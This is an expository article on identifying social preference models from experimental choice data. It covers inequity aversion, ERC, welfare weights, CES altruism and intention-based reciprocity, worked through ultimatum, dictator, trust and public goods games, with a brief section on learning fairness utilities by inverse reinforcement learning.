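# Identifying Social Preference Models from Choice Data

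## Games, choices and the question of identification

A person has social preferences if their utility depends on other people's payoffs or conduct as well as on their own payoff. Economists study these preferences mainly with short games that strangers play for money. In the ultimatum game, one of the best known, a proposer receives $10 and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. With the other person's payoff written first and the decider's own payoff second, a responder who rejects an offer of $2 chooses (0, 0) over (8, 2), giving up $2.

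Several motives would produce that choice. The responder may dislike ending up $6 behind, as in Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. They may mind receiving only a fifth of the total, as in Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's ERC (equity, reciprocity and competition) model. They may put a negative weight on the payoff of anyone who is ahead of them, and so welcome the proposer's loss of $8 for its own sake. These three motives are distributional, because they concern only who gets what. The responder may also not mind the division itself but want to punish the proposer for choosing it, which is intention-based reciprocity. A lapse of attention would also produce the same choice.

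The ultimatum game is poorly suited to distinguishing a dislike of inequality from a desire to retaliate. Charness and Rabin (2002) pointed out in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that the standard games let people destroy money to reduce inequality only when someone has just given them a reason to retaliate.

### Four games

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Observed behavior matches neither prediction. Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first such experiment, for stakes of 4 or 10 German marks. The 21 proposers offered 37% on average, according to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*; when the players repeated the game a week later, the mean offer fell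 to 32% and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen later pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and an average rejection rate of 16%. Responders reject low offers much more often, and most turn down offers of 20% or less, as *Social preferences across different populations* reports.

The dictator game removes the veto, so the recipient has no move. The dictator receives $10 and decides how much to give. Giving $3 produces (3, 7), with the recipient's payoff listed first, and a selfish dictator keeps everything, for (0, 10). *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the money. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that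 gifts cluster at nothing and at half.

Dictators give less than proposers offer, which suggests that proposers in the ultimatum game offer some of the 40% to avoid rejection. This is probably not their only reason, since Capraro and colleagues note that several researchers have found that proposers typically offer more than the minimum they think a responder would accept.

The investment game, or trust game, comes from a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. Two players start with $10 each. The first mover sends any part of their $10 to the second mover, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover returns as much as they like. If the first mover sends $5, the second mover holds $25 and chooses how to split the total. Returning nothing gives the first and second movers (5, 25), and returning $8 gives them (13, 17). A selfish second mover returns nothing, so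 a first mover who foresees this sends nothing and both keep $10. If the first mover had sent everything, the pair would have had $40 in total instead of $20.

EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of 32 first movers in the original experiment sent money, $5.16 on average. Of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. First movers lost about 50 cents on average.

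Sending money in this game is not necessarily generous, because a selfish person who expects to profit will also send it. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large samples in six OECD countries, asked first movers how much they expected to get back. Of those who expected to profit, 83% sent at least half their money. Still, about 29% of the sending decisions were inconsistent with maximising the first mover's own payoff given those expectations.

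In the linear public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool, and every member then receives the same fixed fraction of the pool, whether or not they contributed. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, groups of four played with 40 pence each, and every member received half of the pool. Each penny contributed therefore returned half a penny to the contributor and half a penny to each of the other three. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 80 pence. If one keeps their 40 pence while the others contribute everything, that person ends with 100 pence and the others with 60. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 40. Each person earns the most by keeping their money, whatever the others do, so selfish players contribute nothing. In a meta-analysis cited by *Aging and wisdom*, contributions averaged 37.7% of the endowment across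 27 studies.

Some people in these experiments are purely selfish, but Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, judge from the overall evidence that a large majority have social preferences of some kind. Researchers disagree about which kind of social preferences these people have.

### From utility to choice probabilities

To predict behaviour from a motive, economists need a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a choice rule, which turns those numbers into predicted choices. The simplest choice rule is that people always take the option with the highest utility. Suppose a responder's utility is their own payoff minus alpha for every dollar they are behind, with alpha equal to 0.5. Accepting (8, 2) gives 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and rejecting gives 0, so this responder always rejects this offer.

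Real people are less regular than that, and the same person may accept an offer on one occasion and refuse it on another. A model that allows no exceptions fails at the first one. Most structural estimation, meaning the fitting of an explicit utility function and choice rule to data, therefore uses a rule with some noise in it. The usual one is the logit choice rule, which sets the probability of choosing option a at

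P(a) = exp(lambda × U(a)) / sum over all available options b of exp(lambda × U(b)).

The precision parameter lambda governs how closely choices follow utility. At lambda = 0 every option is equally likely, and as lambda grows people almost always choose the best option. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on lambda and the difference in utility. The responder above, with lambda = 1, rejects the $2 offer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Doubling every utility while halving lambda would leave these probabilities unchanged, so modellers fix the scale of utility. Here, a dollar of one's own counts as one unit of utility when payoffs are equal.

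Noise could also explain a rejection. A selfish responder with lambda = 1 gets utility 2 from accepting the $2 and still rejects it 12% of the time. But under the logit rule, a selfish responder can never reject a positive offer more than half the time, however low lambda is, so selfishness plus noise of this form cannot explain the finding that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

A proposer's choice also depends on a belief about what the responder will do. Suppose a proposer knows that the responder has alpha = 0.5 and lambda = 1. An offer of $2 then has a 27% chance of acceptance and earns the proposer $2.15 on average. An offer of $4 has a 95% chance and earns $5.72, more than any other offer in whole dollars. A proposer who cared only about their own earnings would therefore offer $4, the same 40% that proposers offer on average, so the offer alone would not reveal whether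 the proposer cared about fairness or was maximizing expected earnings.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A researcher faces the reverse problem of inferring the utility function from observed choices. Suppose 20 responders with the same alpha and lambda have each faced the $2 offer, and their true rejection rate is 73%. With 20 choices, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 10 percentage points. With 2,000 choices, it is about 1 point. This is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of observations grows.

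They do not deliver alpha. A responder with alpha = 0.5 and lambda = 1 rejects the $2 offer 73% of the time, and so does a responder with alpha = 1 and lambda = 0.25, who dislikes being behind twice as much but chooses less precisely. Any pair of values with lambda × (6 × alpha − 2) = 1 gives the same rate. A million further responses to the same offer would fix the rate to several decimal places and leave every one of these pairs standing. (They form what econometricians call the identified set, and it is not worthless: every pair in it has alpha above one third.)

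A different offer can distinguish the two responders. When offered $4, the responder with alpha = 0.5 and lambda = 1 rejects about 5% of the time, while the responder with alpha = 1 and lambda = 0.25 rejects about 38%. The researcher would learn more from a few dozen responses to the new offer than from the million responses to the old one.

Econometricians separated these two problems long ago. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) supposed that the exact probability distribution of the observations is known, as if from unlimited data, and asked what could still not be worked out. His leading example was a market in which price and quantity settle where supply meets demand. If someone mixes the true supply and demand equations in fixed proportions, the result can pass for the demand equation as long as it slopes the right way. No number of observed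 prices and quantities will reveal the error, because every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the mixture. But if rainfall shifts supply and does not enter demand, the mixture will contain rainfall and so cannot be the demand equation. The second offer size plays the same role as rainfall.

Two models, or two parameter values within a model, are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices, with the same probabilities, in every situation observed. A parameter is identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks informally whether we would know the parameter if we knew the population that the data come from. This question comes before estimation because no statistical method can reliably recover a parameter that is not identified, even with unlimited data. Identification depends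 on both the kind of data and the assumptions. For example, when lambda is unknown, responses to one offer do not identify alpha, but responses to two suitably chosen offers do, provided that the utility function and the logit rule are correct.

That proviso matters because different motives can lead a responder to reject $2. Suppose a responder does not mind being behind but takes satisfaction in punishing a stingy proposer, and that this satisfaction is worth 50 cents for every dollar by which the offer would leave the responder behind. Rejecting the $2 offer is worth $3 to this person and accepting it is worth $2, a difference of −1, the same as for the inequity-averse responder with alpha = 0.5. At $4 the values are $1 and $4, and the difference again matches. The two responders behave identically at every offer up to half, so varying the offer, which separated alpha from lambda, cannot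 tell them apart. To separate dislike of the gap from anger at the proposer, an experimenter has to present the same payoff pairs when the other player did not choose them. Charness and Rabin did this in some of their games, comparing people's choices after another player's move with their choices between the same two outcomes when that player had no move to make.

Identification does not guarantee that a large sample will be enough. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) studies an experimenter who offers a person pairs of alternatives and records each choice. In one example, the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1, the person always prefers the larger, and the experimenter assumes only that the preference is continuous (has no sudden jumps). Choices between all pairs of fractions strictly inside the interval would establish that the person does not rank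 0 above 1. But after any finite number of those choices, some continuous preference fits all of them and ranks 0 above 1. If the experimenter can also assume that more is better, the estimates converge under fairly general conditions.

Chambers and colleagues also note that choices can at best reveal preferences over the alternatives offered, so any conclusion about other alternatives rests on assumption. That assumption can fail even when the menu changes only slightly. In a 2007 experiment by John List that Capraro and colleagues describe, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something, with a peak at $2.50. When List added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% of dictators took the dollar. It seems that some people preferred giving to keeping on the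 first menu but reversed that ranking on the second, which no utility function defined on payoffs alone can represent.

### Learning a fairness utility from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the corresponding task in machine learning of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. The reward function plays the role of a utility function, and a common assumption is the logit choice rule, which IRL researchers call Boltzmann rationality. A machine that divides money, working hours or scarce places among people needs some standard for comparing divisions. Few people could write theirs down as a formula, but their choices carry information about it, so someone might use IRL to learn a fairness utility. Unlike a record of past choices alone, a learned utility can also rank divisions that nobody in the data ever faced.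 However, observationally equivalent models can imply different choices in these new cases. Suppose a machine has learned from ultimatum games and must now accept or refuse, on a person's behalf, a division of (8, 2) that a coin toss has produced. It should refuse for the responder who dislikes being behind, with alpha = 0.5, but take the $2 for the responder who was punishing stingy proposers.

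## Models that depend only on who gets what

The main distributional models are easiest to compare in a common notation. In the formulas below, x is the decider's own payoff, y is the other person's, and a payoff pair is written (y, x).

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), started from a puzzle. People refuse unfair offers when they bargain in pairs, but in competitive experimental markets they accept extremely uneven divisions. They let cooperation collapse in some public goods games and sustain it in others, where they can pay to punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt asked whether one simple utility function could account for all of this, provided that some people are selfish and others are not. For two people, their function is

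U = x − alpha × max(y − x, 0) − beta × max(x − y, 0).

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Someone who receives 2 when the other person receives 8 has utility 2 − 6 × alpha, and someone who receives 8 when the other person receives 2 has utility 8 − 6 × beta.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than alpha. The last condition means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A person with beta = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their own lead, which they thought very implausible. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make beta negative, but left such people out because they have virtually no effect on the equilibrium of the games they considered.

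Alpha has no upper limit in this model. When a person is behind, giving up a dollar lowers their utility by 1 + alpha, because they lose the dollar and the gap widens by a dollar. Destroying a dollar of the other person's money raises their utility by alpha. They will therefore pay $1 to destroy at least (1 + alpha)/alpha dollars of the other's money, which is $3 when alpha = 0.5 and $1.25 when alpha = 4. A responder with alpha = 0.5 rejects (8, 2), because rejecting destroys $4 for each dollar given up. The same responder accepts (6, 4), because rejecting would destroy only $1.50 per dollar.

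When a person is ahead, handing over a dollar costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2. The person gains from this only if beta is above 0.5. A dictator in this model either keeps everything or splits equally, as Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*. The model does not explain well why a dictator would give $3 out of $10, and Fehr and Schmidt conceded that dictator experiments suggest many people's dislike of being ahead is nonlinear.

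With n people, the decider compares their payoff with each of the others in turn:

U = x − alpha/(n − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − beta/(n − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind).

Dividing by n − 1 stops inequality from mattering more simply because the group is larger.

This version explains why people who hate inequality may still accept it in a market. Fehr and Charness illustrate this with two responders who face an offer of 3% of the money, which is $3 if the total is $100. If both accept, chance decides who gets the $3, and if both refuse, nobody gets anything. A responder who expects the other to accept cannot stop the proposer from taking $97. Refusing leaves this responder $97 behind the proposer and $3 behind the other responder, for a utility of −50 × alpha. Accepting gives an even chance of that outcome and an even chance of winning the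 $3, which has utility 3 − 47 × alpha − 1.5 × beta. Winning is better than losing for every permitted alpha and beta, so the responder accepts. Facing the proposer alone, the same person would refuse $3 if alpha were above about 0.03.

The model treats equality as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defended this assumption for the laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and chance assigns their roles. The assumption is harder to defend when people have earned different amounts, and Fehr and Charness acknowledge that equity does not always mean equality.

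### Caring about one's share

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, had a similar ambition. They wanted one model to cover ultimatum and dictator games, games in which reciprocity seems to matter, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and markets in which sellers compete on price. People in ERC care about their own payoff and their share of the total:

U = v(x, s), where s = x/(total payoff), or 1/n if the total is zero.

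The theory specifies only the general shape of v. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2005) lists the conditions for two players. More money never lowers utility if the share is held fixed. For a given amount of money, utility is highest at a share of one half and falls at an increasing rate on either side.

The rule for a total of zero affects whether the model predicts a rejection. A responder who turns down (8, 2) gives up $2, but their share goes from one fifth to the one half that the rule assigns when both players get nothing. The responder rejects if the benefit of the equal share outweighs the loss of $2.

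For two people, ERC and Fehr-Schmidt inequity aversion both imply a dislike of being behind and of being ahead, but they differ when the total changes. If an offer of (8, 2) is multiplied by ten, to (80, 20), the responder's share is still one fifth and the money is greater. Under ERC, anyone who accepted the small offer must therefore accept the large one, and some who rejected the small offer may now accept. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the gap grows tenfold along with the money, so a responder rejects both offers if alpha is above one third and accepts both if it is below. Adding $6 to each payoff in the original offer instead gives (14, 8). The gap is still $6, so the Fehr-Schmidt penalty stays the same, but the share used in ERC rises from 20% to 36%, closer to one half.

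ERC also places fewer limits on how people value their own money. An extra dollar raises the share of someone who is already ahead, and the conditions on v allow the higher share to reduce utility by more than the dollar itself adds. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, notes that ERC therefore allows people to prefer less money for themselves. Fehr and Schmidt ruled this out by requiring beta to be below 1.

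### Welfare weights

Charness and Rabin wanted to compare rival accounts of social preferences within a single function. In theirs, utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, and the weight on the other person depends on who has more:

U = rho × y + (1 − rho) × x when the decider is ahead,

U = sigma × y + (1 − sigma) × x when the decider is behind.

The full model also has a parameter, theta, that lowers both weights after the other person has misbehaved. Setting theta to zero leaves a purely distributional model.

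The Fehr-Schmidt model for two people is this same function in different notation. When the decider is ahead, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is

x − beta × (x − y) = beta × y + (1 − beta) × x,

so rho = beta. When the decider is behind, it is

x − alpha × (y − x) = −alpha × y + (1 + alpha) × x,

so sigma = −alpha. For the responder with alpha = 0.5 who faces (8, 2), the welfare-weight formula gives −0.5 × 8 + 1.5 × 2 = −1, the same as before. The translation does not change the scale of utility, so the precision parameter lambda in the logit choice rule keeps its value too.

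Inequity aversion, competitiveness and concern for welfare are therefore regions of the same parameter space, and they differ mostly in the signs of the two weights.

| Preference | Welfare weights | Fehr-Schmidt parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | sigma = rho = 0 | alpha = beta = 0 |
| Inequity aversion, with Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions | 0 ≤ rho < 1 and rho ≤ −sigma | 0 ≤ beta < 1 and beta ≤ alpha |
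| Difference aversion, as Charness and Rabin define it | sigma < 0 < rho < 1 | alpha > 0 and 0 < beta < 1 |
| Envy of richer people only | sigma < 0 and rho = 0 | alpha > 0 and beta = 0 |
| Competitiveness | sigma ≤ rho ≤ 0 | beta ≤ 0 and alpha ≥ −beta |
| Concern for welfare | 0 < sigma ≤ rho ≤ 1 | alpha < 0 and −alpha ≤ beta ≤ 1 |
| Concern for poorer people only | sigma = 0 and rho > 0 | alpha = 0 and beta > 0 |
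| Preference for inequality | rho < 0 < sigma | alpha < 0 and beta < 0 |

Some rows overlap; for example, selfishness is a limiting case of both inequity aversion and competitiveness. Difference aversion is mostly broader than Fehr and Schmidt's version because it includes people who mind being ahead more than being behind, such as someone with alpha = 0.2 and beta = 0.4.

Readers who compare published estimates need to check the signs, because conventions differ between papers. Fehr and Charness use alpha for the weight written here as sigma, so inequity aversion appears in their review as a negative alpha. Nunnari and Pozzi had to account for the same reversal when they pooled estimates across papers.

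The signs can also classify people without assuming that preferences are piecewise linear. Kerschbamer assumes, besides some regularity conditions, that whether a person wishes another well or ill depends only on which of them has more. The person's attitudes towards richer and poorer people can each be benevolent, neutral or hostile, which gives nine types. Seven correspond to patterns in the table. The other two are hostility towards poorer people only and benevolence towards richer people only, which Kerschbamer includes for completeness. ERC falls into the inequality-averse type even though it is not piecewise linear. Someone who thinks it fair to earn 20% more than others but unfair to earn 30% more fits none of the nine types, because their attitude changes at a point other than equality.

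Charness and Rabin also have a version for larger groups, in which people care about the lowest payoff and the total as well as their own payoff. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, write it as

U = (1 − gamma) × x + gamma × [delta × (lowest payoff) + (1 − delta) × (total payoff)].

Here gamma measures concern for others' welfare as against one's own payoff, and delta divides that concern between the worst-off person and the total. With two people, the formula reduces to welfare weights. If the decider is behind, the lowest payoff is x, and the terms collect to x + gamma × (1 − delta) × y. If the decider is ahead, the lowest payoff is y, and they collect to (1 − gamma × delta) × x + gamma × y. In both cases the coefficients add up to 1 + gamma × (1 − delta). Dividing by that sum gives

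sigma = gamma × (1 − delta) / [1 + gamma × (1 − delta)],

rho = gamma / [1 + gamma × (1 − delta)].

With gamma = delta = 0.5, sigma is 0.2 and rho is 0.4. A person with these preferences values a richer person's payoff only because it adds to the total, so sigma would be zero if delta were 1.

### Altruism with a price

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) were concerned with whether giving is consistent enough to come from any ordinary utility function, more than with which motive people have. They had dictators divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two people. In one decision, the dictator divided 60 tokens worth one point each if kept and two if passed on. Giving then has a price, so researchers can check it for consistency as they would check purchases of food or clothing. Roughly, a person who chose A when B was affordable should not choose B later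 when A would have cost less than the whole budget. Nearly all of the 176 participants passed this check.

To describe these choices, Andreoni and Miller used a standard function from consumer theory, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

U = [a × x^c + (1 − a) × y^c]^(1/c).

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, measures selfishness. The parameter c, which is at most 1, controls the trade-off between equality and the total. If a = 1, the person cares only about their own payoff. If a = 0.5 and c = 1, only the sum of the payoffs matters. As c falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller payoff matters. As c approaches zero, the function approaches one where the person spends a fixed fraction of the budget on each payoff.

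Changing the price of giving reveals the difference between these preferences. Suppose a dictator has $10 and each dollar given up becomes $2 for the recipient. A person who cares only about the sum gives everything, so the recipient gets $20 and the dictator gets nothing. A person who cares only about the smaller payoff gives up $3.33, and both end with $6.67. A person with a = 0.7 and c close to zero gives up $3, so the recipient gets $6 and the dictator keeps $7. This person would also give $3 if each dollar given up became only $1 for the recipient. At that rate, the piecewise linear models produce such a moderate gift only when the dictator is exactly indifferent.

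CES altruism never puts a negative value on another person's payoff, so it cannot explain why a responder would reject (8, 2). Charness and Rabin's concern for welfare cannot explain it either, and they account for such rejections by adding reciprocity.

### Three people

Games with more than two people can reveal differences between models that two-person games do not. Suppose a decider receives $5 either way and chooses whether two other people receive $5 each or $9 and $1.

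Under ERC the decider is indifferent, because their own payoff is $5 and their share is one third in both cases, and they do not care how the other two divide the remaining $10.

An inequity-averse decider prefers (5, 5), which leaves no payoff gaps and gives the decider a utility of 5. With (9, 1), one person is $4 ahead of the decider and the other is $4 behind. Each penalty is divided by n − 1 = 2, so the decider loses 2 × alpha + 2 × beta of utility.

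A decider with Charness and Rabin's preferences also chooses (5, 5), but because the lowest payoff is $5 instead of $1. The total is $15 either way. The utility difference is 4 × gamma × delta, or 1 when both parameters are 0.5. Andreoni and Miller's function covers only two people. The simplest extension, which adds an equally weighted term of the same form for each further person, also favours (5, 5) when c is below 1 and leaves the decider indifferent when c = 1.

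The Fehr-Schmidt decider responds to the gaps between their own payoff and the others' payoffs, not to how little the person with $1 would get. Suppose the decider's own payoff rises to $10. The others are then $5 and $5 behind, or $1 and $9 behind. Both sets of gaps add up to $10, so the loss is 5 × beta in each case and the decider is indifferent. Someone who cares about the worst-off still prefers (5, 5). Fehr and Schmidt call their form of inequity aversion self-centered because people compare others with themselves and do not mind inequality among the others as such.

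### Hard cases

Cox and Sadiraj gave each person in a pair $10 and let one of them, the dictator, send money to the other, who received $3 for every dollar sent. Sending $4, for example, left the dictator with $6 and the recipient with $22. Inequity aversion rules out every gift, whatever the parameters, because the dictator loses money and ends up with less than the recipient. ERC also rules out every gift, because it lowers the dictator's payoff and pushes their share of the total below one half. Yet 19 of 30 dictators sent something.

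Concern for welfare allows such gifts, but makes them all or nothing. Each dollar sent changes utility by 4 × sigma − 1, so a person sends all $10 if sigma is above 0.25 and nothing if it is below. CES altruism also allows amounts in between. With a = 0.6 and c close to zero, the dictator sends $2, which results in payoffs of (16, 8).

In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the decider can reduce a richer person's money at no cost to themselves by choosing (400, 400) over (750, 400). Inequity aversion with a positive alpha predicts this choice, as does ERC if the decider cares at all about their share. A positive sigma implies choosing (750, 400). Selfish people are indifferent and may choose either, which makes the result harder to interpret. Charness and Rabin add that the motive to reduce the richer person's money is most likely to appear when the decider's own payoff is tied, since acting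 on it then costs them nothing. Someone who chooses (400, 400) may also be competitive rather than averse to inequality. A choice between (100, 400) and (400, 400) would separate these motives, because a competitive person would choose the first and an inequity-averse person the second.

Costly destruction is harder to explain with any of the four models. Andreoni and Miller gave some participants a fixed division of tokens and let them set the value of every token, from 0 to 10 cents. In one decision, the full value produced payoffs of ($13, $1), and a value of 6 cents produced ($7.80, $0.60). Concern for welfare and CES altruism both imply choosing the full 10 cents. Under inequity aversion, utility is proportional to the token value, so a person with alpha above 1/12 should choose zero and anyone else should choose 10 cents. Under ERC, a partial cut loses money without changing the share,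 so only a cut to zero could be worthwhile. Eight of the 34 participants cut the value in at least one such decision, but only one ever cut it to zero. Noisy choices could account for some partial cuts, but a partial cut is not the best option under any of the models.

Besides List's dictator game with a taking option, other experiments have produced results that no function of payoffs alone can explain. According to Capraro and colleagues, some dictators pay $1 to avoid playing the dictator game. With $10 at stake, leaving produces (0, 9), while staying and keeping everything would produce (0, 10). No model above ranks (0, 9) higher. Capraro and colleagues also describe an experiment in which responders turned down more offers when the option was labelled as rejecting the proposer's offer than when it was labelled as reducing the proposer's payoff. The payoffs were the same under both labels,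 so a distributional model must predict the same choices.

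## Models that depend on intentions and beliefs

A responder who faces (8, 2) may react differently if the proposer could have offered an equal split than if the only other option was to keep everything. In a distributional model, the alternative makes no difference because the payoffs are the same. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine someone dividing 10 Swiss francs with them and to rate the kindness of each division from −100 to 100. The average rating of (8, 2) was −71.9 when the other person could have chosen any division in whole francs. It was −31.5 when the other person had no choice, and −9.1 when every alternative would have left the student with less.

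### The mini-ultimatum experiments

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether people act on such judgements. They gave proposers only two possible offers. One was always (8, 2), and the other varied between four games. The 45 responders decided in advance how they would answer each offer, so the experimenters learned every responder's answer to (8, 2) whatever the proposers did. Cox and colleagues list the counts:

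| Alternative to (8, 2) | Responders rejecting (8, 2) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 20 of 45 | 44% |
| (2, 8) | 12 of 45 | 27% |
| (8, 2), so no real choice | 8 of 45 | 18% |
| (10, 0) | 4 of 45 | 9% |

In every row the responder chooses between (8, 2) and (0, 0), so any distributional model predicts the same rejection rate in all four rows. Raising alpha or lowering lambda would change all four predictions by the same amount.

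A distributional model can still explain why eight responders rejected an offer that the proposer could not avoid making. But noise can explain it too, so these rejections are weak evidence for inequity aversion. A selfish responder with a lambda of about 0.77 would reject $2 in 18% of cases and $5 in only 2%, and nobody in the experiment rejected (5, 5). The responses to (10, 0) are harder to explain by noise. Selfish responders are indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 0), so about half should reject (10, 0), but 40 of the 45 did. They may have disliked being $10 behind, or they may have wanted to punish a proposer who could have given them $2.

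### Measuring kindness

In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) proposed a model in which people sacrifice money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, but are less willing to do so as the stakes grow. He built it on psychological games, in which utility depends on players' beliefs as well as their actions. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced this framework in 1989.

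To judge how kind a proposer is, the responder starts from what they think the proposer expects them to do. Given that expectation, each possible offer would give the responder some payoff. Rabin sets aside wasteful options, meaning those where another option would make one player better off and neither worse off. The midpoint between the responder's highest and lowest payoffs among the remaining options is the equitable payoff. Then

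kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

where the lowest payoff in the denominator can come from any option, including a wasteful one.

Suppose the responder thinks the proposer expects acceptance. If the alternative to (8, 2) was (5, 5), the proposer could have given the responder 2 or 5, so the equitable payoff is 3.5 and the kindness of the offer is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −0.5. If the alternative was (10, 0), the proposer could have given 2 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 1 and the kindness of the same offer is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = +0.5.

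The same formula measures the responder's kindness to the proposer. Rejecting (8, 2) is wasteful, so the equitable payoff for the proposer is 8. Accepting has a kindness of 0, and rejecting has a kindness of (0 − 8)/(8 − 0) = −1. Each player's utility is

U = own payoff + (other's perceived kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

When the alternative was (5, 5), accepting gives 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and rejecting gives 0, so the responder accepts. But Rabin did not fix the units in which money enters the formula. If a dollar counts as 0.1 instead of 1, accepting gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the responder rejects. When the alternative was (10, 0), the responder accepts at any scale.

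A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which both players do the best they can given their beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is always a fairness equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is one too if the stakes are low enough, because each player sees the other giving up money for them. Rabin pointed out that altruism with a constant weight on the other's payoff cannot produce both outcomes, because someone willing to give up 2 so that a cooperator gains 4 should also give up 1 so that a defector gains 5.

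Inequity aversion can also produce both. A person with beta above one third prefers (4, 4) to (0, 6), so they cooperate with a cooperator. They also prefer (1, 1) to (6, 0), so they defect against a defector. Forcing the other player to cooperate separates the two explanations. The decider still chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 6), and an inequity-averse person still cooperates. In Rabin's model, the decider defects, because people feel no gratitude for a favour that the other person had to do. Rabin acknowledged that the effect is so stark because he had left out ordinary altruism.

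Another of his examples shows that beliefs can matter even when the other player's action and options stay the same. A man and a woman choose separately between the opera and a boxing match. Both would like to go together, but he prefers the opera. Suppose she goes to the boxing match. If he thinks she expected to meet him there, he bears her no ill will and joins her. If he thinks she expected him to be at the opera, he concludes that she gave up a pleasant evening to spoil his. If the stakes are low enough, he then goes to the opera to spite her. A utility function defined only on outcomes cannot rank joining her above going to the opera in one case and below it in the other.

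### When one player moves first

In Rabin's model, players choose complete plans at the outset. This is a problem in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, because mutual cooperation can be a fairness equilibrium even if the second mover also plans to cooperate after a defection. That plan does not lower the second mover's payoff as long as the first mover cooperates, and in the model the second mover need not reconsider if the first mover defects.

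In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 1998), players revise their beliefs at each new stage of the game, and so revise how kind they think the other player is. A second mover who has just seen the first mover defect regards the first mover as unkind and defects too.

Their measure of kindness is the payoff given minus the equitable payoff, without the division. If the responder thinks that the proposer expected acceptance, the kindness of (8, 2) is −1.5 against (5, 5) and +1 against (10, 0). Utility is

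U = own payoff + k × (own kindness) × (other's perceived kindness),

where k measures the strength of reciprocity. Accepting (8, 2) has a kindness of 0 towards the proposer and rejecting has a kindness of −8. When the alternative was (5, 5), rejecting is therefore worth k × (−8) × (−1.5) = 12k, against 2 for accepting, so the responder rejects if k is above 1/6. When the alternative was (10, 0), the responder accepts whatever the value of k.

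The threshold changes if the responder thinks the proposer expected a rejection and so meant to leave them with 0 when they could have had 5. The equitable payoff becomes 2.5 and the kindness of the offer falls to −2.5, so rejecting is worth 20k and the threshold drops to 0.1. Someone with k = 0.12 accepts if they think the proposer expected acceptance and rejects if they think the proposer expected rejection, so their choice confirms the expectation in both cases.

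This creates a new identification problem. Rejecting is worth 2.4 both to a responder with k = 0.12 who thinks the proposer expected rejection and to a responder with k = 0.2 who thinks the proposer expected acceptance. The two behave identically in this game, even though the second cares much more about reciprocity. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure responders' beliefs about what proposers expected, or make an assumption about those beliefs, such as that they are correct.

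Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, did collect such beliefs. About 80% of first movers chose what was best for them either in money or under the theory of reciprocity, and most of the rest were kinder than the theory allows. The 80% includes people who simply maximized their earnings, so it gives the theory only modest support.

### Combining outcomes with intentions

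In both models, an offer that the proposer could not avoid has a kindness of zero, so no responder should reject it. The models also predict that no one will reject (8, 2) when the alternative was (10, 0). Across these two situations, responders in the mini-ultimatum games rejected (8, 2) in 12 of 90 decisions. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, but the Zurich students also rated (8, 2) as unkind in both situations. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger deliberately left out distributional concerns to isolate reciprocity, but thought that both motives probably affect behavior.

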